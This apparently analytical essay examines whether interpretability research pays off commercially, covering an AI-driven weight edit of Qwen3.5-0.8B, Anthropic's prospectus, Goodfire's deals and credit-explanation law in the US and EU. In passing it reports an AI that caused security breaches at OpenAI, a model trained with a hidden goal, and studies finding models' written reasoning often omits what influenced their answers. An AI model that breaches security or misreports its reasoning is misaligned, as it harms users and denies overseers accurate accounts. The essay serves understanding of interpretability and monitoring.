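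A proxy task can also measure understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues to discover it. But critics doubt that understanding will remain the goal in practice. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has to justify its overhead while competing with black-box methods that have none, so researchers will keep whatever raises the score, whether or not it explains anything. One commenter on DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

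DeepMind's standard is the right one for a developer seeking an edge within a year or two, because customers pay for a better model however the developer got it. The critics have a stronger point about the longer term. Researchers explained induction heads before anyone had a product to improve, and that work later helped people design hybrids. DeepMind's team accepts that some of the field should keep doing such work, though its members disagree about how much.

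### The edit to a small Qwen model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a result that seemed to contradict the sceptics. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at maths without training it. Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The researchers predict that language models will soon optimise neural networks by reasoning about the weights.

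Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run Qwen on batches of practice problems up to 50 times. Its instructions already mentioned loops as a possible fault, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, point out. Astra confirmed this by reading Qwen's answers, most of which repeated themselves until they ran out of room. It then wrote short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and compared the activations to get a direction v, much as a developer would build a persona vector. Finally, it changed the weights of two layers to stop them adding v to the model's activations. In its standard form, this edit replaces a weight matrix W with

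W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

where v has length 1. Whatever the input, the layer's output then contains nothing in the direction of v. Astra's version changed 131,072 weights. The work took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, and 4.7 of those hours went on waiting for a service to come back.

Qwen got better scores because it finished more answers. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the loops didn't make the model better at maths. They also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

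An easier way to stop the loops was to turn off Qwen3.5-0.8B's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its makers warn that this mode is prone to loops, and they leave it off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a user's test of the unedited model with the mode off.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score | Answers that ran out of room |
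|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.9% | 93.0% |
| Edited, thinking on | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| Unedited, thinking off | 44.0 to 51.7%, depending on how answers are counted | 0.3% |

Turning thinking off gave about the same gain as the edit. In a separate replication by Jonathan Coletti, the edit lowered the score by 2.2 points when thinking was off, which is the default, so anyone who installed the edited model and kept that setting got a slightly worse model. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off doesn't repair the weights. That would matter to a developer who needed the thinking mode, but Takehi's team tested that mode with a different sampling setting and a much lower token limit than Qwen's makers recommend for competition maths.

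It is harder to tell whether the edit shows understanding or search. Blind search could hardly have found the right 131,072 weights among 800 million in 50 attempts. Astra had a correct idea about what caused the loops, and acting on it also raised the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. That counts as understanding of one fault, as Sharkey and colleagues use the word. But Astra also relied on trial and error. With 10 and 25 runs instead of 50, the MATH-500 scores were only 12.3% and 14.1%, respectively. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the researchers tried each budget once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

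Astra also didn't need a new kind of insight. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent researcher would have done the same with known steering methods. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is mathematically a form of activation steering, and they improved it by training part of it. They do credit Astra with one good choice. It built the direction from short invented texts, which worked much better than Qwen's real answers.

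A less publicised experiment by the same MIT group is better evidence of understanding. A small network controlling a car had to back the car up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 attempts. Astra edited 3.5% of the network's weights in one go, with no tools and no chance to test the change, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 attempts. Maier cautions that this is one task and one edit. Astra also failed all four times it had to pick out a sycophantic language model from weights alone.

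One developer would find it hard to keep any of this to itself. The steering recipe was already public, and the MIT group released its logs. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, used an open model on a laptop to repeat one of the tests, in which a model has to work out which game a network was trained to play. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) extends the idea to models that edit themselves or repair a damaged copy. The work now needs fewer skilled people. An AI agent diagnosed and repaired a fault in under a day with no researcher guiding it, and a developer with many such agents could look for faults in every model it trains.

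### Small models and production models

Researchers have used internals to change a model's behaviour mostly in open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Published results from production models are mostly about finding problems. Anthropic used steering to expose behaviour that its tests of Sonnet 4.5 had missed, and Google uses probes to monitor Gemini. The closest thing to a training benefit in a frontier model comes from Claude Opus 4.6, where descriptions of activations led researchers to faulty training data. This is a convincing example of debugging, but Anthropic might have found the same data by searching for English prompts with Russian answers.

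Internal signals could be more or less useful in larger models than in the small ones tested. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which makes prompting harder to beat. But they may also represent their own mistakes more accurately, which would make probes better rewards. And as their claims become more specialised, checking them from outside gets harder. A frontier developer could find out by comparing probe rewards with a small text-based judge on the same budget. At Goodfire's prices, the probe rewards would be a trivial part of the cost.

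## Who pays for understanding, and whether one developer can keep the benefit

A developer that uses internal signals to train a better model benefits directly from its own work. Amodei's commercial argument depends on businesses choosing Claude, or paying more for it, because Anthropic can explain its models better than rivals can explain theirs. Two events in 2026 provide some evidence on this. Anthropic filed to go public, which meant describing its business to investors, and OpenAI held talks about buying Goodfire.

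### Capability, reputation and understanding

An insurer buying a model to assess claims might choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes, or prefer a supplier that its board and regulator regard as careful. It might also want evidence from inside the model about why the model rejected a claim. The insurer is paying for understanding only in the third case, but sales figures don't distinguish between the three.

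An insurer that wants accuracy will switch developers when a rival's model makes fewer mistakes. One that wants a careful supplier will probably stay even if the supplier's models are weaker for a while, but may leave after a scandal. An insurer that wants to see inside the model will ask for access in its contract, and it may be better off with an open-weight model, which any specialist it hires can examine.

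Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises. Companies are liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, so their lawyers prefer "may" to "will". That liability also makes a prospectus a better guide than an essay to what a company will stand behind. Interpretability research is probably part of how Anthropic presents itself to the market, but so are its safety policies and unusual corporate structure, and a customer could find all of these reassuring without ever seeing an explanation of anything Claude did.

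According to the prospectus, model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Total revenue for the quarter was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so the new versions earned more than $13.6 billion. Customers evidently move to the newest models quickly, as buyers who want capability would. This doesn't prove that they move for capability, because developers also retire old models and make new ones the default.

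Such fast turnover also limits how long a discovery about one model stays valuable. If researchers need five months to work out why a model misreads a certain kind of contract, the developer has already made most of its sales of that model. The discovery is then valuable only if the next model has the same fault, or if the researchers can reuse the method to find the next fault sooner.

### A weak quarter for Claude

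The third quarter of 2026 also offers rough evidence of what keeps customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at 45% over the three months, extraordinary for most companies but a slowdown for Anthropic. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some customers also had trouble with the data retention terms for Claude Fable, and business may be slower in summer.

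Anthropic was as well known for interpretability in that quarter as in the one before, so whatever its research added to its reputation did not make up for weaker models. The data retention problem suggests that trust does matter to businesses, but they were worried about what happens to their documents, and looking inside the model would not have addressed that worry. One quarter is weak evidence, and growth might have slowed further without the company's reputation for safety.

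Another, simpler explanation for Anthropic's success with businesses is that it pursued them first. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on enterprise customers, and warns that the lead could be fleeting. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement, but any estimate of interpretability's contribution to sales has to account for that early focus.

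None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the prospectus is about interpretability. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Interpretability could help in the ways McGrath proposes for training, but it would be one input among many, and customers would pay for the resulting capability without knowing or caring where it came from.

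Anthropic's spending on interpretability is not good evidence of demand either. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders will therefore have little power to stop research that doesn't pay. If a conventional company spent the same amount for years, outsiders could more safely infer that it expected a return.

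### Why businesses choose a model

A mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures also suggests that buyers put capability first. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had switched suppliers. Menlo concluded that buyers change models more for better performance than for lower prices. Within a month of its release, Claude 4 Sonnet accounted for 45% of use among Anthropic's customers, which is consistent with the fast turnover in the prospectus.

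Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, surveyed 100 chief information officers in the same year. It found that 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier, largely because different models were better at different jobs. Security and cost had become more important in the officers' decisions. Neither firm is independent, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. But they have backed competing developers, and both describe buyers who compare models on performance.

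These surveys also show why a developer might not need a large advantage to keep a customer. If only about one buyer in nine changes supplier in a year, a developer has time to catch up after a rival releases something better. Andreessen Horowitz found that switching was becoming harder as companies built agents with long chains of instructions tuned to one model. A developer could profit from understanding its model by fixing faults before customers became annoyed enough to switch, and the customers would notice only that the model caused them less trouble.

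Buyers say they want explanations. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. People often report concerns that they don't spend money on. The gap could also mean that nobody was selling a good remedy, and demand might appear if somebody did. "Explainability" in a survey could also refer to any account of a decision, including a post-hoc one. Buyers with a legal duty to explain their decisions may have less choice about paying.

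A survey would easily miss a small premium, though, because no customer would notice so small an effect on its own decision. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. If customers paid 1% more because of what the company knows about its models' internals, that would bring in $680 million a year, enough to employ several hundred researchers at $1 million each. The evidence from buyers therefore counts against Amodei's picture of whole industries choosing Claude because it is explainable, but it can't rule out that the research pays for itself.

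To settle the question, a developer could offer some customers the ordinary model and others, at a higher price, the same model with a report on the internal evidence behind each important decision. Capability and reputation would be the same for both groups, so the extra revenue would measure what understanding is worth to customers. A third group could get reports that the model wrote about itself, to separate the value of understanding from the value of having any explanation.

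### What developers sell now

No frontier developer is known to sell anything like that report. The closest product with a public price is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. OpenAI launched its small embedding model in 2024 at two cents per million tokens. Embeddings are made of a model's activations, so buyers are in a sense paying for internals. But they use the numbers to search and sort documents, and because the numbers come from a separate model, they don't explain why ChatGPT gave a certain answer.

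Frontier developers use their models' internals without charging customers for it. For example, Google's probes for Gemini save it money on screening requests, and it might pass on some of this saving through lower prices. Customers don't get the probes' readings, and most have probably never heard of the probes.

Developers have reasons not to give customers access to a model's internals. Someone who could read a model's activations on demand could use them to look for ways around its safeguards or to train a cheaper copy. Wrong explanations could also create legal trouble for the developer, for example if a customer relied on one to justify rejecting an insurance claim. Developers could avoid some of these problems by selling summaries they have checked, but checking takes time and skilled people.

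This leaves an opening for open-weight models. Only the developer of a closed model can examine its internals, but that monopoly doesn't extend to other models. A hospital that values inspection over having the most capable model can choose an open one and hire a specialist to examine it. To win such a customer, the closed developer has to offer enough extra capability to make up for the missing access, or start providing access.

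### Goodfire's customers

Goodfire is the best-known company whose business is understanding models. Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for it in April 2025. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. B Capital led the round, and Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures also took part. Their investment shows that they expect interpretability to be valuable, but the opinion of the last three is not quite independent, because they had already invested in Anthropic, the company most committed to interpretability.

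The announcement names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, among Goodfire's partners. It gives no revenue figures, and partners may pay little or nothing. Goodfire offers what it calls a model design environment, a platform for examining models, changing their behaviour and monitoring them in use. Its staff work with customers on the platform, and it says it is selective about partners. That sounds more like a specialist consultancy than a mass-market software business. Consulting can be very profitable, but revenue tends to grow only as fast as the company can hire experts, unless AI agents take over much of the work.

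Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, is the clearest case of a partner that wanted understanding for its own sake. It had built a model of epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work. Goodfire examined the model and identified a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) for Alzheimer's. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a large model of this kind. A prediction of Alzheimer's is useful by itself, but someone who also knows what the prediction depends on can design a simpler test or ask why that signal is connected with the disease.

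McGrath had worked on an earlier example, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. In both cases, the model had learned something that people didn't know, and the explanation was useful even without the model. A bank that wants a mortgage decision explained is in a different position, because its staff already know how to assess a mortgage. Scientific discovery may therefore be a better market for understanding than the financial and safety-critical work that Amodei had in mind. It would be a market for companies like Goodfire as much as for frontier developers, since many scientific models are small or open and their owners can let anyone examine them.

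### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

OpenAI's demand for interpretability came after its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how this had happened, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The two companies discussed both a partnership and an acquisition, and Goodfire has done assessment work inside OpenAI.

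The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. That is a lot for a young company with no published revenue, and much stronger evidence of demand than a survey answer. But no sale was completed, and companies explore many purchases they don't make. Even the full price would be modest by industry standards, since Anthropic takes in $5 billion in about 27 days. A developer of that size could reasonably spend as much on a moderate chance of a small improvement, or on preventing one very expensive accident.

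The circumstances also suggest that OpenAI needed to find out why its model had done damage, more than it wanted a feature that would attract customers. Avoiding breaches can still be a competitive advantage, because customers leave suppliers they don't trust and a developer may have to delay its next release while it investigates. The benefit would be fewer losses, which are harder to see in the accounts than income from a new product.

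OpenAI had its own interpretability researchers and could already read Goodfire's papers, so it would have had little reason to consider spending $5 billion if published methods had been enough. It was presumably interested in Goodfire's staff, its unpublished work and the software that lets a team apply these methods to very large models. Altman's interest in Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, fits this explanation, and OpenAI would have been paying partly to rehire him.

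### Selling to one developer or to several

The talks reportedly ended partly because Goodfire saw more value in selling to several developers. Some simple arithmetic shows what it would have to believe. Let n be the number of developers that would buy from an independent Goodfire, v what each would gain over the years if the others bought too, s the share of that gain Goodfire could charge for, and W the value of its other business, such as medicine. Staying independent is worth more than an offer P if

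n × s × v + W > P

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers would buy from Goodfire, that it could charge each of them half of what they gained, and that the rest of its business were worth $1 billion. To turn down $5 billion, Goodfire would have to expect each developer to gain more than $2 billion, which is about 3% of one year's revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. Goodfire could therefore turn down the offer without expecting to transform any developer's business.

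The decision also suggests what kind of benefit Goodfire expects to sell. A tool that mainly helped one developer take customers from the others would be worth far more if only one developer had it. Once they all had it, none would gain customers from it, and competition would pass most of the benefit on as lower prices, so the seller would do best by accepting one very large offer. But if the tool mainly prevented accidents or found faults in training data, each developer would gain almost as much when its rivals had it too, and selling to all of them would bring in more.

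Goodfire's preference fits the second situation better, so it is evidence against the idea that understanding will give one developer a decisive edge. The evidence is mild because the founders could have had other motives. Goodfire's stated mission is to make AI in general safer and easier to understand, which would be harder as a department of one developer. Its valuation had also been rising fast, so the founders may have expected a better price later. A single buyer might also have closed the medical business or lost its customers.

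Anthropic's stake in Goodfire also shows that investing in a supplier does little to secure exclusive use of its tools. Goodfire still talked to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and if OpenAI had bought the company, Anthropic would have received part of the price. An investor shares in the supplier's profits, which is a reasonable way to benefit if the whole industry ends up paying for interpretability. To keep the tools from rivals, the investor would have to buy the company, or sign a contract that forbids sales to them and compensate the supplier for the lost business.

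### What a developer can keep

A developer's strongest protection is that nobody else can examine the internals of its closed models without permission. If Anthropic learns that a batch of training data caused an unwanted behavior in Claude, OpenAI can't discover this by studying Claude from outside, and its own models may not have the same problem. Such knowledge is easy to keep secret but hard to benefit from for long, because it concerns one model and the prospectus suggests that most of a model's revenue comes early.

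Methods stay useful for longer but are harder to keep exclusive. Anthropic's researchers publish many of theirs, and outsiders sometimes reach the same idea independently, as with natural language autoencoders. Independent suppliers also no longer need a frontier developer's permission to practise on large models. In February 2026, Goodfire published an account of how it collected activations from a model with a trillion parameters. A supplier can build anything it learns from such work into the tools it sells to everyone.

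A developer could publish less, but it would lose the kind of outside help that turned induction heads into new architectures, and it might find hiring harder because many researchers want to publish. Anthropic would have a further problem, because its leaders argue that interpretability makes AI safer for everyone. Withholding a method that could prevent accidents at other developers would be hard to reconcile with the public purpose in its charter. It would be easier to justify withholding a method that only makes training cheaper, though McGrath's work shows that the same tool can often do both.

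Methods also spread when researchers change employers. McGrath led a research team at Google DeepMind before joining Goodfire, which says it recruited from frontier developers and leading universities. Much of the field works in or near San Francisco, and California doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Researchers who leave can't lawfully take code or confidential documents, but they still remember which approaches failed, and this knowledge may save a new employer months of experiments.

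Experienced staff are still the slowest part of the advantage to copy. An employee who leaves can take an idea to a rival, but the rival also needs people who can run the tools on a new model, recognise a misleading result and get the training team to act on it. Anthropic has spent years building such a group. OpenAI was interested in buying a whole company when it could have hired a few of that company's researchers, which suggests it thought building an equivalent group would take too long.

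Using an outside supplier such as Goodfire is faster, but its staff would see the internals of one developer's unreleased models while working for that developer's competitors, one of which owns part of Goodfire. Contracts can forbid the supplier to pass on details. In May 2026 Goodfire also announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an outside auditor checks over several months that a company's data controls work. Neither measure can stop the supplier's staff from using the skills they gain on one developer's models when they work for another. A developer with a very valuable discovery would probably want to keep it in-house and use the supplier for problems that every developer has.

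How much money this protects depends on how long rivals take to catch up. Suppose an interpretability method raised a developer's revenue by 1%, and rivals needed six months to copy it. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the developer would take in about $340 million more over those six months. If an independent supplier sold the method to everyone on the same day, no buyer would gain a lead, although every buyer might still have a better model. To keep a lasting edge, a developer would have to keep producing such methods, or apply the methods everyone has to each new model faster than its rivals do.

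## Whether laws on explanation require access to internals

Few buyers seem willing to pay extra for a model because its developer can explain it, but a legal duty to explain decisions could force them to. Amodei believes some buyers already face such a duty, and he calls the opacity of AI models "literally a legal blocker" in fields such as mortgage assessment. Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they refuse credit, and people in the European Union have a related right. But the reasons only have to be true and specific, and a lender can often meet that standard without looking inside a language model.

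### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, also entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

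The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even without the word "short". If a scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of their car, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

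The lender must therefore give accurate reasons, but two phrases can be enough. A page of sensible reasoning does not meet the requirement if it names the wrong factors. The commentary does not require the lender to describe the computation that connects the factors to the decision.

Approvals don't need reasons, but when a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application and an employee then refuses it, the CFPB requires reasons from both stages. By analogy, if a lender let an opaque language model approve the strongest applicants and sent everyone else to its staff, it would still need to know why the model had not approved each applicant the staff refused.

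The CFPB's categories fit language models badly. The regulation distinguishes statistically validated scoring systems from "judgmental" ones, and the reasons given under a judgmental system must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. A language model that reads a file and recommends refusal isn't a person, and it doesn't award points for each factor like a conventional scoring system. Whichever category a court chose, the lender would have to name factors that affected the outcome.

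### Which guidance still applies

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct advice about AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must give applicants reasons as specific as those required of other lenders, and that not understanding an algorithm is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms when none of them fitted.

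Both circulars were in force when Amodei published his essay in April 2025, and they were the best official support for his claim. The CFPB withdrew them on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal did not change the law. The circulars were the agency's interpretation of the Act and Regulation B, which remain in force along with the official commentary. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn circulars in court. A refused applicant can therefore still argue that a lender gave inaccurate reasons, though a federal agency is less likely to make that argument for them.

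Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the CFPB's three main changes were to remove liability for neutral policies that have a discriminatory effect, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns refusal notices. Opponents are challenging the new rule in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027.

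The first change could make lenders less interested in model internals. The 2026 steering experiments exposed bias in credit-scoring tasks that a standard black-box audit had often missed. Until July, federal credit law gave lenders a clear reason to look for such bias, even if it was unintentional. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and other laws may apply, but under Regulation B alone, such an audit now protects lenders from less legal risk.

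### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also care about models because a bad one can lose a bank money. From 2011, federal guidance on "model risk" described how banks should build, test and monitor their models. Banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so it shaped what companies had to provide to sell models to banks.

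On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced that guidance. The new version, summarised in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers whether a model's design is sound and whether its results are reliable. But it excludes generative AI, including language models, and AI agents, because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank for not following it. They also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

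A bank that uses a language model to read applications and a statistical model to score them would therefore have guidance only for the scoring. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI, which could lead to firmer guidance.

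In November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the federal government's new term for AI and doesn't refer to machines that surpass people. The framework explicitly includes credit decisions and bases the level of risk more on the consequences of a failure and the amount of human oversight than on the technology's sophistication. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

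Explainability is a small part of the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it as one of several factors a bank may consider when classifying a use of AI, along with whether a decision can be reversed. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and reminds banks that their legal duties haven't changed, but it sets no enforceable standard.

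The OCC does regard opacity as a problem. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a report in which the agency expected that banks might extend generative AI to important financial decisions and named "lack of explainability" among the difficulties. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, are also preparing to ask about AI. Their umbrella group has published questions and document lists that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). An examiner could reasonably ask how a bank knows that its stated reasons are accurate, but the bank could answer with test results, without evidence from the model's activations.

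### The right to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

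The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

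This ruling supports Amodei's argument less than the phrase "actually applied" might suggest. It rules out an invented explanation, but a lender can find out how different data would have changed a result by rerunning the model with that data, without access to its internals. A circuit diagram would probably fail for the same reason as the formula unless someone translated it into ordinary language.

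The right doesn't cover every use of a model. If a loan officer seriously reviews each case, the decision may not count as fully automated. But a lender can't avoid the law by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions on explanation. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must describe, where relevant, what the system can do to help explain its results. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear explanation from the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.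 High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that price life and health insurance.

Both articles were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since postponed the main high-risk requirements for them, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, kept its August 2026 date. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

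Article 13 could eventually give developers a reason to compete on explanation, because a bank would need usable information from its supplier. But the bank needs to interpret the output, and a developer could help it do so with documentation, test results and a tool that shows which inputs mattered.

### One refused mortgage, explained four ways

Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage after a language model has read the applicant's payslips, bank statements and a letter about a recent job change. The bank could produce its reasons in at least four ways.

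The bank could use the language model only to copy figures from the documents into a form. A separate, simple scoring model would then assign points for each figure, and anyone could check the total with a calculator. In this invented example, an applicant needs 155 points.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments compared with income | 20 | 45 | 25 |
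| Time in current job | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Savings | 35 | 37 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 48 | None |
| Total | 120 | 160 | 40 |

The CFPB accepts a method that picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. Here, the bank would name debt payments and time in current job. These reasons match the scoring exactly because the score is computed entirely from the points.

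The language model could still have made a mistake, such as treating a single $900 payment as a monthly debt. Staff can check that against the bank statement, and an applicant who sees debt payments on the notice knows what to dispute. The method is less reliable if the bank uses the language model for judgments as well as figures. If the form includes a "job stability" rating that the model based on the letter, the bank may also have to explain how the model reached that rating, which the points don't show.

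The bank might prefer to let the language model assess the whole file, because the letter contains useful information that a form would miss. The bank could then use feature attribution to measure how much each factor affected the assessment. One common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, starts with a reference applicant and replaces their details with the refused applicant's, one at a time.

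Suppose the model gives the reference applicant a 10% risk of default. With the refused applicant's debts the estimate is 22%, with their job history it is 12%, and with both it is 40%. Debts add 12 percentage points if the bank changes them first and 28 if it changes them second, an average of 20. Job history adds 2 or 18, an average of 10. The two averages add up to the full 30-point increase, so debts count as the main reason.

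The bank doesn't need the model's internals for any of this, so it can use a closed model such as Claude. But it has to run the model many times. An exact calculation with ten factors takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs. If each file is 5,000 tokens long and the model costs $1 per million tokens, that comes to about $5 per refusal. Testing only a sample of the combinations would cost less.

The results depend on the choice of reference applicant, and some combinations may describe people who are very unlikely to exist. More seriously, the method attributes the decision only to factors the bank has listed. If the model reacted to awkward English in the applicant's letter, but the bank listed only debts, income and job history, the method would miss the real reason. The CFPB allows other methods for scoring systems if their results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes. A language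 model has no points table to compare with, so the bank would have to persuade a court or regulator that its method was accurate enough.

The cheapest option is to ask the language model why it recommended refusal, which takes a few hundred words of output. The answer will probably read better than anything the other methods produce. An accurate answer would satisfy Regulation B, but the bank can't tell from the answer alone whether it is accurate.

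Experiments give good reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A bank's model might similarly be influenced by an applicant's neighbourhood but write only about debts. In another example from 2025, Claude gave a mistaken account of how it adds two numbers, though it had no obvious reason to hide anything.

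The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, asking a model for its reasons worked well if it had learned to give true ones, but other copies of the model described a false rule just as confidently. Lindsey's observation about Claude Mythos 5.2 also suggests that written reasons may become less complete, because the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

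None of these experiments measured how often a language model gives false reasons for refusing a loan, and Chen's models are old by the standards of December 2026. A bank could estimate the error rate for its own system by changing the factor the model named and checking whether the recommendation changes. If the model cites the applicant's debts but still recommends refusal after the bank sets them to zero, something else was enough to cause the refusal. The debts may also have been enough on their own, so the check could wrongly flag some true explanations, but it would catch many false ones with only a few extra runs.

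**An account from the internals.** The bank, or a developer working for it, could record the model's activations as it processes the file and look for features connected with debts, employment or the applicant's background. It could then suppress a feature and see whether the recommendation changed. Unlike attribution, this might reveal a factor nobody had thought to list, such as non-native English. It could also reveal that the model had inferred something the bank never gave it, such as the applicant's ethnicity.

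An account like this could in principle come closest to the real computation, but circuit tracing has been too slow and incomplete for a mortgage file, which may contain thousands of words. The newer tools that describe activations in text can make up details, which is the fault the bank is trying to avoid. AI agents could reduce the labour, though someone would still need to validate their conclusions.

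The bank would then have to turn the result into two or three phrases for the notice. If the attribution was right, both methods would lead to the same phrases, and the applicant would gain nothing from the more expensive one.

| Source of the reasons | Would they satisfy US law? | Do they match the real computation? | Cost per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | Yes, if staff check the figures | Exactly, for the scoring step | Very low |
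| Feature attribution | Probably, with evidence of accuracy | Partly, and only for listed factors | Several to about 1,000 model runs |
| The model's own reasons | Only when they are accurate | Sometimes, so the bank must test them | A few hundred words of output |
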